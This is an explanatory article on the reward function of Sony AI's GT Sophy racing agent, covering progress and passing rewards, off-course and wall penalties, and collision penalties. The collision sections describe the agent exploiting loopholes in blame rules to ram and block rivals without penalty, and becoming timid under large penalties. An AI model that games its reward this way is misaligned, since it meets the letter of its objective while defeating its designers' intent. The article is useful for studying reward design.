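# Sportsmanship Penalties in the Reward Design of Gran Turismo Sophy

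## Racing stewards, Gran Turismo and what GT Sophy was rewarded for

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is a computer program that drives racing cars in the PlayStation 4 game *Gran Turismo Sport*. Sony AI, a Sony research company, built it with help from the game's developer, Polyphony Digital. In October 2021, GT Sophy beat a team of four of the world's best human players. It learned its racing lines and overtaking moves by reinforcement learning, rather than having them programmed in. In this method, a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well.

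The number comes from a reward function, a formula that the designers write. A formula for speed is fairly easy to write, but racing drivers must also stay on the track and avoid hitting other cars to slow themselves down. A program rewarded only for speed and passing gains by cutting corners, bouncing off walls and ramming rivals, so Sony AI subtracted reward for such conduct. Researchers call this subtraction a penalty. It applies only during training, unlike a steward's penalty, which makes a driver lose time in an actual race.

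Four copies of GT Sophy raced against the same four human players at two events, on 2 July and 21 October 2021, at Polyphony Digital's headquarters in Tokyo. Each event used three tracks, which Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes as a test of different skills. The first race was four laps of Dragon Trail Seaside in fast road cars, with walls at the edge of the tarmac and little room for error. The second was six laps of Autodrome Lago Maggiore GP, which has steep slopes and hairpins, in GT3 racing cars. The last was seven laps of the Circuit de la Sarthe, the course of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, in cars that exceed 300 km/h, with double points for every finishing position. The designers had the most trouble with collisions at Sarthe.

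### What stewards tolerate and what they punish

As Sony AI's *Peeking Under the Hood of GT Sophy* (2022) points out, Gran Turismo's software does not fully enforce the rules of racing, so elite events employ a steward, a judge who reviews incidents on the track and decides which driver, if any, deserves a penalty. Computer chess and Go need no such judge, because the rules leave nothing to interpret and the software blocks illegal moves.

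*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), the main scientific account of the project, notes that a small amount of unintentional contact between cars is common and that officials accept it. If the driver in front brakes a fraction of a second earlier than expected, the driver behind may be unable to avoid contact. A driver could remove that risk by always giving way, but *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (Sony AI, 2022) observes that such a driver would never win. Some defence of a position is likewise part of racing, but too much makes a pass impossible or dangerous.

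Stewards must judge how much contact is acceptable. The written rules describe conditions under which a driver may be punished, but they are ambiguous, so stewards also consider context, such as what happened to the cars just after the contact. The same initial tap can leave a rival's car undisturbed or send it into the gravel.

Formula 1 has written down more of its penalty guidance than most racing series, but its stewards still have considerable discretion. The FIA, the governing body of world motor sport, gives them guidelines that list about 100 common infringements with a recommended penalty for each. Most of these penalties are not mandatory, and stewards choose from a range. According to The Race's *All you need to know about a big F1 penalty guidelines reveal*, the guidelines distinguish between ordinary collisions, collisions with no immediate and obvious effect on the race, and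 collisions that a driver apparently caused deliberately or recklessly. The recommended penalty for the last category is a ten-second stop-and-go or 30 seconds of added time, plus four penalty points on the driver's licence. Stewards therefore have to judge a collision's consequences and the driver's state of mind, neither of which can be determined by measuring the impact.

Human experts disagree about stewards' rulings. *Gran Turismo Sport* had an FIA-sanctioned championship with its own stewards, and GTPlanet's *Competitors and Viewers Criticize Stewarding at FIA GT Championship’s Nurburgring World Tour* reported that complaints from competitors and viewers reached a new high after the Nürburgring round. Anyone trying to turn stewarding into a formula therefore had to work without a standard that the sport's own followers agreed on. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, says in Sony AI's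 *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset of rulings to learn from.

When a steward penalises a driver in the game, the game engine slows the car to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until the penalty ends. Where the cars would otherwise be doing 300 km/h, the penalised car loses about 56 metres every second, which is several car lengths and often several places. A driver who shoves another car to gain one position is therefore usually worse off after the penalty, which gives human players a good reason to drive fairly. GT Sophy did not have this reason during training because no steward was judging its driving.

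### How the agent learned to drive

GT Sophy is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. It observes its own car (velocity, acceleration, and the load and slip of each tyre), the shape of the track over roughly the next six seconds of driving, and the position and motion of nearby cars. It has two controls, one ranging from full braking to full throttle and the other from full left to full right steering. It sets both ten times a second. Wurman and colleagues tested rates between 5 and 60 times a second and found no substantial gain above ten.

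A neural network called the policy turns each observation into a choice of steering, throttle and braking. These choices are useless at first. According to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), an agent practising alone on the track could complete laps slowly after an hour, was about as quick as the game's built-in computer-controlled drivers after eight hours, and was close to the best tenth of human players after a day. Cutting the last few seconds and fractions of a second from its lap time took another eight to ten days. The game cannot run faster than real time, so Sony AI gathered experience in parallel, with up to 20 cars on each PlayStation. Training agents to race in traffic took 21 machines between 7 and 12 days.

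For every tenth of a second of this driving, the training software stored a record of what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received. It then drew on these records at random to adjust the policy. Only the reward marked one piece of driving as better than another, so the designers had to express everything they wanted from the agent through that number. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, call the reward function the designer's primary tool for communicating a desired behaviour. They note that most people would recognise an agent that wins races "while maintaining good sportsmanship", but that this phrase is very hard to express as a quantity.

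The agent does not simply grab the largest reward on offer in the next tenth of a second. It learns to maximise a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less:

total = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ was 0.9896, so a reward loses about one per cent of its value for each tenth of a second it is delayed. A reward 66 steps, or 6.6 seconds, away counts half as much as an immediate one. At 30 seconds, or 300 steps, a reward keeps about 4 per cent of its value, and at a minute it keeps 0.2 per cent.

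A lap of Sarthe takes more than three minutes and the race there lasts more than twenty, so for most of the race the finishing order is too distant to influence the agent. A steward's penalty would also come too late. Even if Sony AI had hired stewards to judge the training races and the game had slowed the guilty car at the next penalty zone, a slowdown a minute after the offence would have counted for almost nothing against the metres gained immediately. To deter fouls, a penalty had to arrive in the same tenth of a second as the offence or very soon after it.

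GT Sophy was trained with a new learning algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC). It trains the policy (the actor) alongside other networks (the critics) that estimate how much discounted reward will follow from a given action in a given situation, and it adjusts the policy towards actions that the critics rate highly. The critics in QR-SAC predict a spread of possible outcomes, described by 32 points, rather than just an average as ordinary critics do. This suits racing, where the same attempt to pass on the inside may end in a clean pass or in the barrier. The algorithm also adds up several steps of actual reward, seven in the October version, before it relies on a prediction for the rest. Wurman and colleagues found that, without the quantile part, the agent would not have been faster than the best human in time trials at Maggiore.

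None of this machinery determines fault. The agent's observations included a contact flag, which switches on when its car touches another. The flag is the same whether the agent hit a rival or a rival hit the agent, and whether the contact was a light brush or a crash that ended somebody's race. The game did not indicate whether a steward would have penalised the contact. The designers spent a long time trying to infer blame by combining the flag with speeds and positions, but the result would still be a guess, and the agent would learn from it as if it were the truth.

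### The reward for progress

GT Sophy's designers wrote eight reward terms, though they never used all eight on the same track. They scored each step of driving by multiplying each term by a weight and adding the results. Two terms rewarded progress along the track and gaining on rivals. The other six penalised leaving the track, touching walls, letting the tyres slip and three kinds of collision.

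The obvious thing to reward in a race against the clock is a short lap time. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it works badly. A lap time arrives once a lap, after more than a thousand decisions on any of the three tracks GT Sophy raced, and nothing in it identifies which of those decisions helped. They replaced it with a running measure of progress, and GT Sophy inherited the idea. Take the car's position, find the nearest point on the centre line of the track, and measure how far along the centre line that point lies from the start. If the distance is l before a step and l′ after it, then

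progress reward = l′ − l

in metres. A car at 200 km/h on a straight earns about 5.6 per step and a car at 300 km/h about 8.3. The agent hears within a tenth of a second whether it is getting on with the job, and as long as the discount factor is high enough, collecting the most progress comes close to setting the shortest lap time.

Maximising progress along the track's centre line is close to minimising lap time, but not identical. Discounting favours reward that comes soon, and Fuchs and colleagues found that this weakens the incentive to brake, because braking reduces progress now to gain more later. Measuring progress along the centre line also rewards cutting corners, since a car that goes straight across the inside of a bend is credited with the bend's full centre-line length while driving a shorter distance. For that reason, GT Sophy earned no progress reward while it was off course.

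With other cars on the track, a different weakness appeared. Wurman and colleagues report that if the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, collecting large progress rewards without risking a serious collision. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can reach 200 km/h and the car ahead 198 km/h. Passing would then give the agent one per cent more progress on every later step, worth about 5 units in total after discounting. A failed attempt that left it stationary for five seconds would lose it about 217 units. A pass is therefore worth trying only if the chance of such a crash is below about one in forty. An agent still learning to drive in traffic will seldom have a risk that low, so it stays behind. The progress reward does not depend on position, so second place at almost the same speed earns almost as much as first.

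### The passing bonus and the case for ramming

The agent also needed a reward for being in front. Because future rewards were discounted, a reward for winning would have come far too late to teach it anything, and most training runs stopped after 150 seconds anyway. Sony AI adapted an idea from *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which had trained an agent to overtake cars driven by the built-in AI by rewarding it at each step for every metre it gained on a nearby car. The agent earns this reward both while closing in from behind and while pulling away after passing, so it does not have to complete a pass by chance before it learns that overtaking is worthwhile.

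GT Sophy's version works as follows. For each opponent i, let dᵢ be the distance from the agent to that opponent along the centre line, positive if the opponent is ahead and negative if behind. Write dᵢ′ for the same distance one step later. Then

passing bonus = Σᵢ (dᵢ − dᵢ′) · nᵢ

where nᵢ is 1 if the opponent was between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead of the agent at the start or at the end of the step, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all opponents, so an agent in a tight pack can gain on several at once. The window is short. At 300 km/h a car covers 40 metres in about half a second, and a rival further up the road than that contributes nothing.

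The bonus is symmetric. If an opponent 15 metres behind closes to 5 metres, dᵢ goes from −15 to −5 and the agent loses 10 units. Wurman and colleagues give two reasons for charging the agent as well as paying it. The first is that a bonus for gains alone could be milked. An agent could pass a rival, ease off, let the rival back through at no cost, pass again, and collect the same metres on every round. With the charge in place, any such round trip adds up to zero. The second reason is that the charge encourages the agent to defend when somebody tries to come past, which a racing driver has to do. (It does not say how to defend, and an agent that swerves across a rival's path protects its bonus as effectively as one that brakes later and takes a better line.)

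The researchers trained versions of GT Sophy without the passing bonus and raced them in groups of four against an earlier version. The results confirmed that the bonus was important to the team score.

But the formula contains only distances. Take a rival 5 metres ahead of the agent on the way into a corner. The agent does not brake in time, or does not brake at all, and hits the rival's rear bumper. The rival slides wide, and by the time both cars are pointing the right way the rival is 15 metres behind. The distance d has gone from 5 to −15, and the passing bonus has paid the agent

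5 − (−15) = 20 units.

A clean pass that ended with the same gap would also have earned a reward of 20, because the rewards for the individual steps add up to the total change in distance. Discounting favours the collision because it gains the distance sooner. A shove that moves the rival back 20 metres at an even rate over two seconds has a discounted value of about 18 units, while a patient overtaking move that gains the same distance in ten seconds has a value of about 12.5.

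The symmetry makes the problem slightly worse. A rival who has been passed fairly is still at full speed and may well retake the place, in which case the agent loses the reward it gained. But a rival who has spun into the gravel soon drops more than 20 metres behind and out of the window. By then the agent has gained at least 25 units, and it loses none of them unless the rival catches up again.

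Ramming can still reduce the agent's reward under this scheme, because the impact can slow or spin the agent too, losing it progress and perhaps places to other cars. How often ramming increases the agent's total reward depends on the weights on the two rewards and on the agent's skill at it, which it can practise thousands of times. Neither reward includes a penalty for harm to the other driver. Song and colleagues had seen the need for one, and their overtaking reward already subtracted an amount for car-to-car contact that grew with the square of the agent's speed.

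## Penalties for leaving the track and touching walls

Even on an empty track, an agent can gain time unfairly by cutting corners or sliding along walls. Both get around the limited grip of the tyres. To follow a bend of radius r at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, so taking the same bend at twice the speed requires four times the grip. Racing drivers therefore brake before a sharp bend. Cutting across the inside lets a driver turn less sharply, or not at all, and keep most of the speed. Sliding along the outside wall also lets a driver brake less, because the wall provides some of the sideways push.

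The designers wanted the agent to be able to use the inside of a bend, but only up to the edge of the track. In *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to drive from images of the game's screen. They point out that the progress reward favours shorter paths through corners. Taking a shorter path is good driving until the car crosses the edge of the track, when it becomes cheating, even though the next metre inwards may gain just as much time as the last one. The reward therefore had to change abruptly at the edge.

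### Where the track ends

GT Sophy's designers used the game's own off-course ruling, which applies when three or more of a car's tyres are out of bounds. Wurman and colleagues explain that they could not rely on the edges in the track map, because kerbs and other tarmac outside those edges often count as in bounds.

The agent's map gave it the precise positions of the left and right edges, and it received a signal whenever the game ruled it off course. Unlike human players, it could not see kerbs or surfaces beyond the edges and could sense them only by driving on them. It had to learn by trial and error how far past the mapped edge it could go at each corner, using the reward to determine when it had gone too far.

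### Withholding the progress reward

Researchers call it masking the reward when they withhold the progress reward while the car is off course. Masking removes the direct benefit of taking a shortcut, but the shortcut can still benefit the car overall.

Suppose a chicane (a tight pair of bends in opposite directions) is 200 metres long on the centre line. A car that stays on the tarmac and averages 100 km/h takes 7.2 seconds to get through it and earns 200 units of progress reward. A second car goes straight across the grass, covering 150 metres at 250 km/h in about 2.2 seconds. Without masking, it would earn the same 200 units for the chicane, plus about 350 more on the road beyond in the five seconds it saved.

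With masking, the second car loses the 200 units and does not get them back when it rejoins the track, because the reward for each step covers only the ground gained in that step. But it keeps the 350 units from the road beyond. After 7.2 seconds it is 350 metres further up the road than the car that obeyed the rules, and has 150 more units of reward. Discounting reduces the totals to about 218 units for the second car and 141 for the other. Grass would slow a car more than this example allows, but any shortcut that saves enough time still earns more reward. If there were rivals nearby, the second car would also get a passing bonus.

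### The off-course penalty

Sony AI therefore added a charge for being off course at all. On Seaside and Maggiore it was

off-course penalty = −(time off course) × v²

where the time off course is in seconds since the last observation, at most 0.1, and v is the car's speed in km/h at the end of the step. Wurman and colleagues say that they used the square of the speed to discourage further the kind of corner cutting that can gain a car a great deal of ground.

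At Sarthe, cars went much faster and the corners were particularly easy to cut. The squared penalty threatened to produce enormous values there, so the designers used speed instead of speed squared:

off-course penalty at Sarthe = −(time off course) × v

The designers doubled this penalty in the first and final chicanes, which are the hardest parts of that track. The following table gives the penalty for a full step (0.1 seconds) off course at various speeds, before they multiplied it by a weight.

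| Speed | Squared penalty | Linear penalty | Linear penalty, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 360 | 6 | 12 |
| 100 km/h | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 200 km/h | 4,000 | 20 | 40 |
| 300 km/h | 9,000 | 30 | 60 |

With a weight of 0.01, for example, the squared penalty at 200 km/h would still be 40 units, about seven times what the car would have earned by staying on the track.

The squared rule also penalises a faster cut across the same ground more heavily, while the linear rule does not. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the linear penalty is a fixed amount per metre driven off course. A car that crosses 50 metres of grass at 200 km/h is off course for 0.9 seconds and receives a penalty of 180 units. At 300 km/h it crosses in 0.6 seconds and the penalty is again 180. Under the squared rule, the penalty would be 36,000 units at the lower speed and 54,000 at the higher one. The linear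 rule used at Sarthe therefore penalised the agent no more for crossing the grass quickly than for crossing it slowly, even though the quick crossing saved more time.

This may be one reason the chicanes needed a double penalty, since a car gains the most there by going straight on. The car in the earlier example, which spent about 2.2 seconds off course at 250 km/h, would receive a penalty of 540 units under the linear rule and 1,080 with doubling, compared with a gain of 150 units after masking. At equal weights the penalty would clearly outweigh the gain, but whether it did in training depended on the penalty's weight.

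In the same two chicanes, the designers also masked the passing bonus. Wurman and colleagues say they did this to strongly discourage the agent from cutting the corner to collect the bonus. The mask also removed the bonus for a clean pass and the penalty for being overtaken, so the agent could gain reward there only from progress. At other corners the passing bonus still applied, so the off-course penalty had to be large enough to outweigh it.

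These reward terms depend on accurate timing. The agent ran on a separate computer and communicated with the game over a network that was occasionally slow. If a delay made a step last longer than a tenth of a second, the step would include too much progress or too much time off course, and the agent would learn from a reward that did not match its driving. The team filtered such steps out of the training data.

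The penalties did not always keep GT Sophy within bounds. In the October race at Sarthe, both it and the human drivers received several small penalties for leaving the track, particularly in the final chicane.

### The wall penalty

Sony's researchers had encountered the problem of wall contact before GT Sophy existed. When Fuchs and colleagues first tried to train their time-trial agent with a reward for progress alone, it ground along the walls instead of slowing down for sharp curves, partly because discounting weakened the incentive to brake.

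The researchers then tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall. The agent ignored the penalty if it was low, but a high one made it brake fully and stand still to avoid any risk of touching a wall.

Fuchs and colleagues do not explain why no intermediate value worked, but some arithmetic suggests a reason. If the fixed penalty is 1.5 units per step, a car at 200 km/h, which earns about 5.6 units per step, can scrape along a wall and still keep nearly three quarters of its reward. An untrained agent that bumps along a wall at 5 km/h earns only about 0.14 units per step, less than a tenth of the penalty. A penalty too small to deter a fast car can therefore still leave an untrained agent worse off than if it stood still, which brings neither reward nor penalty.

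Their solution was to make the charge depend on the car's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed:

reward = progress − c × v² while the car is touching a wall

with c set to 0.0005. They justified this by the physics of hitting a wall, which costs a car more of its acceleration the more energy it has. If v is in metres per second, the charge comes to about 1.5 units per step at 200 km/h and about 0.001 units at 5 km/h. A beginner can therefore blunder into walls at low speed almost for free and go on learning to drive, while contact at racing speed costs a noticeable share of the reward.

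The agent trained this way beat the fastest human lap in all three settings Fuchs and colleagues tested. It did not keep a safe distance from the walls, since the reward penalized it only for contact. The game's built-in AI does keep a margin, so it has to take tighter curves, and it exited some of them up to 50 km/h slower. An expert player who raced in two of the settings called the agent's driving very aggressive. He said he could technically drive the same line, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 he would touch the wall and ruin the lap. Imamura and colleagues, who used the same form of reward, likewise found that their agent narrowly avoided the inner wall at most corners.

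Because the agent left so little margin, it depended on conditions staying as they were in training. When Fuchs and colleagues delayed its reactions by 100 milliseconds without retraining it, it braked too late for the sharpest curve, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds. When they reduced tyre grip, it ran into the outer edge of the track at the three sharpest curves. A penalty of this kind changes only what the agent learns, so it does not restrain the car after training.

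GT Sophy's wall penalty also uses squared speed, but it takes account of how long the contact lasted:

wall penalty = −(time touching a wall) × v²

with time in seconds since the last observation and speed in km/h. The game updates its physics 60 times a second, while the agent observes it only ten times a second, so a car can brush a wall and come away again between two observations. A check made only at the moment of observation would miss such a touch. GT Sophy's training software instead kept a running total of contact time and charged for any increase, so a touch lasting one sixtieth of a second cost a sixth as much as one lasting a whole step at the same speed.

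The penalty for a full step against a wall at 200 km/h is 4,000 units before weighting, the same as for a full step off course under the squared rule. The wall penalty had no separate linear version for Sarthe. Fuchs and colleagues had no off-course penalty, and they probably had less need for one because two of their three settings used a track lined with walls, with little open ground for a car to cut across.

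### Large penalties and unstable learning

Squaring the speed made the penalties effective deterrents, but it also caused problems for the critics, the networks that predict future reward. A critic is trained to reduce its loss, which measures the gap between its prediction and a target. The target combines the seven steps of actual reward with a prediction of the reward after that.

With the same illustrative weight of 0.01 on the off-course penalty, seven steps on the track at 200 km/h add about 38 units to the target after discounting, while seven steps off course at that speed subtract about 271. A small steering movement half a second earlier may determine which happens, so the critic has to predict very different totals for situations that look almost the same. When it gets one of these wrong, the error is far larger than usual.

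Reducing the weight does not solve this, because it shrinks all the penalties in the same proportion. Under the squared rule, a step spent off course at 300 km/h is penalized 25 times as heavily as one at 60 km/h, whatever the weight. If the designers reduced the weight until the largest penalties were manageable, the smallest would have little effect. The linear rule used at Sarthe reduces that ratio to five to one.

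Wurman and colleagues report that the off-course penalty and the rear-end penalty, a collision term that also contains a square, could produce values large enough to make the critics' training unstable. This happened even though they used a type of loss (a quantile Huber loss) that grows in proportion to a large error rather than to its square. They reduced the problem by gradient clipping. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for every adjustable value in the network, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. If the overall length of this list, taken as a vector g, is greater than 10, the software scales the whole list down:

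g becomes g × 10 / ‖g‖

A gradient of length 50, for example, is multiplied by 0.2. Its direction stays the same, so the critic still learns that leaving the track is penalized, but one extreme batch of driving records cannot undo much of what it has learned from the others. However, the software calculates the gradient from 1,024 records at once, so when an extreme penalty triggers the clipping, ordinary driving records in the same batch also have less effect on the critic. Only the critics had their gradients clipped. The policy network did not need clipping because the penalties affect it only through the critics' predictions.

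### What happened without the off-course penalty

Wurman and colleagues tested the off-course penalty by training five agents with it and five without it, each from a different random starting point. They used the July 2021 time-trial version of GT Sophy on Maggiore, with no other cars. Agents trained with the penalty averaged 114.47 seconds per lap and stayed within bounds on 98 per cent of laps, compared with 115.07 seconds and 90 per cent for those trained without it.

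The fall from 98 to 90 per cent is to be expected, and means that five times as many laps broke the track limits. The agents without the penalty were also 0.6 seconds slower, which is more surprising because the penalty was meant to remove an unfair source of speed. That is a large gap at this level. Valerio Gallo, one of the champions who raced against GT Sophy's lap times in July, had a best time of 114.466 seconds on this track, and on average, the agents with the penalty matched that time.

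Wurman and colleagues do not explain the slower laps. One possible reason is that Maggiore offers few shortcuts worth taking, so most of the excursions were mistakes, such as running wide at the exit of a corner. Masking the progress reward would discourage these mistakes somewhat in both conditions, but the penalty discourages them much more strongly, and an agent trained with it may settle sooner on lines that it can hold lap after lap. This is an inference that the published averages cannot confirm.

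The experiment also did not test a crowded race at Sarthe, where removing the penalty could have had a much larger effect. The agents drove alone at Maggiore, so they could not earn a passing bonus by cutting a corner, and Sarthe is the track where Sony AI found corners particularly easy to cut.

### The same penalties in later agents

Sony AI's later agents for *Gran Turismo 7* have kept both penalties, though in a simpler form. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent to set fast laps alone, using a small camera image of 64 by 64 pixels and measurements from the car itself. It had no track map while driving, so it had to find the edges in the picture. Its two penalties were

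shortcut penalty = −(time off course) × speed

wall-hit penalty = −(time touching a wall) × speed

The off-course penalty was meant to stop the agent cutting corners, and the wall penalty to stop it using walls to change direction quickly. Time off course still counts from when at least three tyres are outside the track limits. The exception made for Sarthe in 2021 now applied to every track, and to walls as well. Vasco and colleagues do not give a reason for the change, although they kept the gradient clipping limit at 10.

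Each penalty had a weight of 10, against 1 for progress. The linear penalty is proportional to the distance driven off course, so it can be compared directly with the reward for progress. If speed is in metres per second, the penalty for each metre off course cancels the reward for ten metres of progress. If speed is in km/h, as in GT Sophy's formulas, it cancels the reward for 36 metres. In either case, a shortcut would have to save a lot of distance to be worthwhile.

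The agent still drove close to the edge of the track despite these penalties. In one chicane at Monza, it took a line closer to the track limits than the fastest human player did and lost only 16.5 per cent as much speed, which gained it 0.24 seconds. Vasco and colleagues also started some training runs with the car off the track by up to 5 per cent of the track's width, which presumably gave the agent practice at getting back on.

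Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*, extended this work to races against 19 computer-controlled cars. They used the same two formulas and kept the weight of 10 for shortcuts, but raised the weight for hitting a barrier to 20. Their progress formula has no exception for off-course driving, so an agent that cuts a corner is still rewarded for the progress it makes there. But the off-course penalty is at least ten times as large as that reward for every metre, which makes the masking that GT Sophy needed in 2021 almost redundant.

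*Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) describes a similar design outside Gran Turismo, in which the agent earns progress only while it is on the racing surface. Its edge penalty multiplies the square of the car's speed by a measure of how far the car is to one side, scaled so that anything above 1 is off the track. The penalty therefore grows as the car strays further, whereas GT Sophy's depended on speed and time off course but not on how far out the car was. GT Sophy also used the game's ruling on whether a car was off course, while the test driver's designers required all four tyres to be inside the white lines and then added any extra space that human drivers had used in their recorded laps.

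The definition of "off course" has also changed within Gran Turismo research. In the version of GT Sophy that Ma and colleagues used as their baseline, the penalty depends on the longest time that any one tyre was off course since the last observation, so a single tyre over the line incurs it. Ma and colleagues compared that version's hand-written reward function with others they had generated automatically, which generally contained the same kinds of terms, including penalties for track violations and collisions.

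## Early collision penalties and the loopholes the agent found

The off-course and wall penalties relied on exact data from the game, such as how long a car had been out of bounds. For collisions, the data showed only that contact had occurred. Sony AI first penalized the agent for every contact, which made it too timid, and then tried to penalize it only for contacts it had caused, which made it too aggressive. In Jalopnik's *Sony Trained An AI To Be So Good At Gran Turismo*, Peter Wurman, who led the project, says the whole team underestimated how hard it would be to avoid both faults.

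### A charge for every collision

The first reward functions penalized the agent for any collision, whoever had caused it. Sony AI tested the resulting agents against some of the best players at Polyphony Digital and found them overly cautious at times. The agents braked while a rival was passing, braked too much when following another car, and gave way when a rival came close. A human opponent who noticed this could have gained places by driving towards them.

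To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. When it raced against people or the built-in AI, it pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove around the track alone.

One cause was that the agent also paid for other drivers' mistakes. If C is the charge for a collision, then

expected charge = C × (a + b)

where a is the number of collisions the agent can expect to cause and b is the number it can expect others to cause. Practice reduces a, because the agent learns to brake earlier or leave more room. It does much less for b, since a rival who misjudges a corner may hit the agent however well it is driving. The surest way to reduce b is to stay away from other cars. In a real race a steward would penalise the rival for such a collision, but in training the agent paid.

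A large collision penalty can make pulling over worthwhile. Suppose the agent is driving at 200 km/h with seven rivals just behind it, and every reward term has a weight of 1. If it stops for five seconds, it loses about 278 units of progress reward. It loses another 60 units of passing bonus for each rival that goes from 20 metres behind to 40 metres ahead, or 420 for all seven. The total loss is about 700 units, or somewhat less after discounting. Suppose also that staying in the pack would lead to two collisions that the agent cannot prevent. If the penalty is 50 units per collision, the agent loses only 100 units by staying and should race on, but at 500 units per collision it loses 1,000 and should pull over. Once the rivals have passed, it can collect progress reward at full speed with no car near enough to hit it.

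The same arithmetic explains the milder forms of timidity. If a rival alongside has a one-in-five chance of touching the agent, a penalty of 500 units makes the expected loss 100 units. If the agent brakes to let the rival through, it loses at most 60 units of passing bonus, plus a little progress.

Fuchs and colleagues had seen something similar when a high fixed penalty for touching walls made their agent stand still. But because walls do not move, an agent can learn with practice to avoid them without slowing down much, whereas it cannot learn to avoid every mistake another driver might make.

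Sony AI says other factors also contributed to the timidity. It later found that a more skilful agent, trained against better opponents, could race well despite a small penalty for every collision. At this stage, however, the team tried to solve the problem by changing the penalty.

### Trying to determine blame

The new aim was to penalize the agent only for collisions it caused. In the formula above, b would then add nothing to the penalty, and the agent could hold its line beside a rival without being penalized for the rival's errors.

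Sony AI considered training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into categories. Each example would have been a collision, labelled with the car that was to blame, if either was. The classifier could then have judged every contact during the agent's training in place of a steward. Sony AI dropped the idea because it did not have enough labelled collisions. Such labels take time to produce because, as Alisa Devlic notes in Sony AI's 2026 retrospective, stewards decide only after watching replays.

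The team instead wrote rules by hand, using the little data it had and conversations with stewards who judge esports races. Wurman and colleagues describe these rules as instantaneous penalties based on an analysis of the situation in which the cars collided. Stewards also consider what happens to the cars after a collision, which these penalties could not do.

A penalty rule could in principle also have waited for the outcome of a collision. With GT Sophy's discount factor, a penalty that arrives three seconds after a collision keeps about 73 per cent of its value. But the observations that Wurman and colleagues list include a flag for current contact and no record of earlier contact. Three seconds after a pass, an agent that had shoved its rival aside might observe much the same scene as one that had passed cleanly. The critics, which used less than a second of actual reward before relying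 on predictions, could not then have predicted which agent was about to be penalised, and would have attributed some of the penalty to clean passes as well. This may be why the team used instantaneous penalties, although it does not give a reason.

Sony AI's accounts do not give the text of any blame rule, the number of rules it tried, or the size of its labelled dataset or the penalties. The abstract of *Training Champion-level Race Car Drivers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team's 2021 preprint, mentions a reward function that enables the agent to follow "under-specified racing etiquette rules" but does not list its terms. It also reports the results of the July event, which took place after the team had replaced the blame rules.

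### Contact that cost nothing

Sony AI reports that under every version of the blame rules, the agent found loopholes that let it collide with an opponent without being penalized. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in ways the designers did not intend.

Sony AI does not describe the individual loopholes, but a made-up rule shows how they can arise. Suppose the rule penalises the agent only when it hits a car in front at a closing speed of more than 10 km/h. The agent can then touch a rival's bumper at 5 km/h and accelerate mid-corner, pushing the rival wide. It can also draw partly alongside, so that the rival no longer counts as being in front, and steer into its door. The rule penalises neither move, and either can still earn the agent 20 units of passing bonus if it sets the rival back 20 metres.

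The designers could add a clause for pushing and another for steering into a car alongside. But cars also touch gently in fair racing, so the new clauses would need limits too, and contact just inside those limits would again go unpenalized.

A blame rule can also make blocking less risky. When every collision reduces the agent's reward, swerving in front of a faster car is risky because that car may hit it from behind. A rule that penalizes only the car behind removes this risk, while the passing bonus still rewards the agent for keeping its rival back. Sony AI does not say that its rules worked this way, but its agents did learn to block too aggressively.

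The agent could get around the rule without understanding it. During training it varied its steering and braking partly at random, so it sometimes hit other cars in ways the rule did not cover. When such a collision gained ground, training made the agent more likely to repeat it. Sony AI later wrote that the agents were crashing into opponents "on purpose". This fairly describes how the driving looked, but for training to produce this behaviour, the collisions only had to earn more reward than the alternatives.

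### The test before the July event

Just over a week before the first event against the champions, Sony AI raced its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best players. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively when opponents tried to pass. The players warned the team that agents driving this way in the event would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship. Jalopnik describes footage of similar driving, in which GT Sophy brakes far too late for the first chicane at Dragon Trail and hits two rivals.

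Sony AI attributes the failed test to the loopholes in its blame rules. It does not explain why the problem was found so late, but the way the team measured sportsmanship may be part of the reason. The first manuscript of the scientific paper said that the team had chosen training opponents that did not show unsportsmanlike behaviour. According to Nature's *Peer Review File*, one referee asked what that meant precisely. The researchers replied that the term had no precise definition. They said they had used some proxy measures that pointed in the right direction, and had run "a few tests" with very good drivers at Polyphony Digital to collect their impressions.

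If a team counts fouls with the same blame rule it uses in training, an agent that has found a loophole in the rule will appear to have stopped committing fouls. Sony AI does not say whether its automatic measures had this weakness in June 2021. The players at Polyphony Digital did not depend on the rule, so they could recognise a shove that it did not cover.

Training an agent to race in traffic took at least a week, so the team had time for at most one full round of training, though it could train several agents in parallel. The team replaced the blame rules with a small penalty for any collision and larger penalties for the worst kinds, then trained a new batch of agents and tested them to choose the best.

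The new agents were good enough to race in July without being disqualified, but they were still somewhat timid. On the last lap at Sarthe, one of them braked and let Tomoaki Yamanaka past. Sony AI traced this partly to the agent's training, in which opponents could rarely catch it from behind, so it had little practice at being overtaken.

### Why better blame rules made the driving worse

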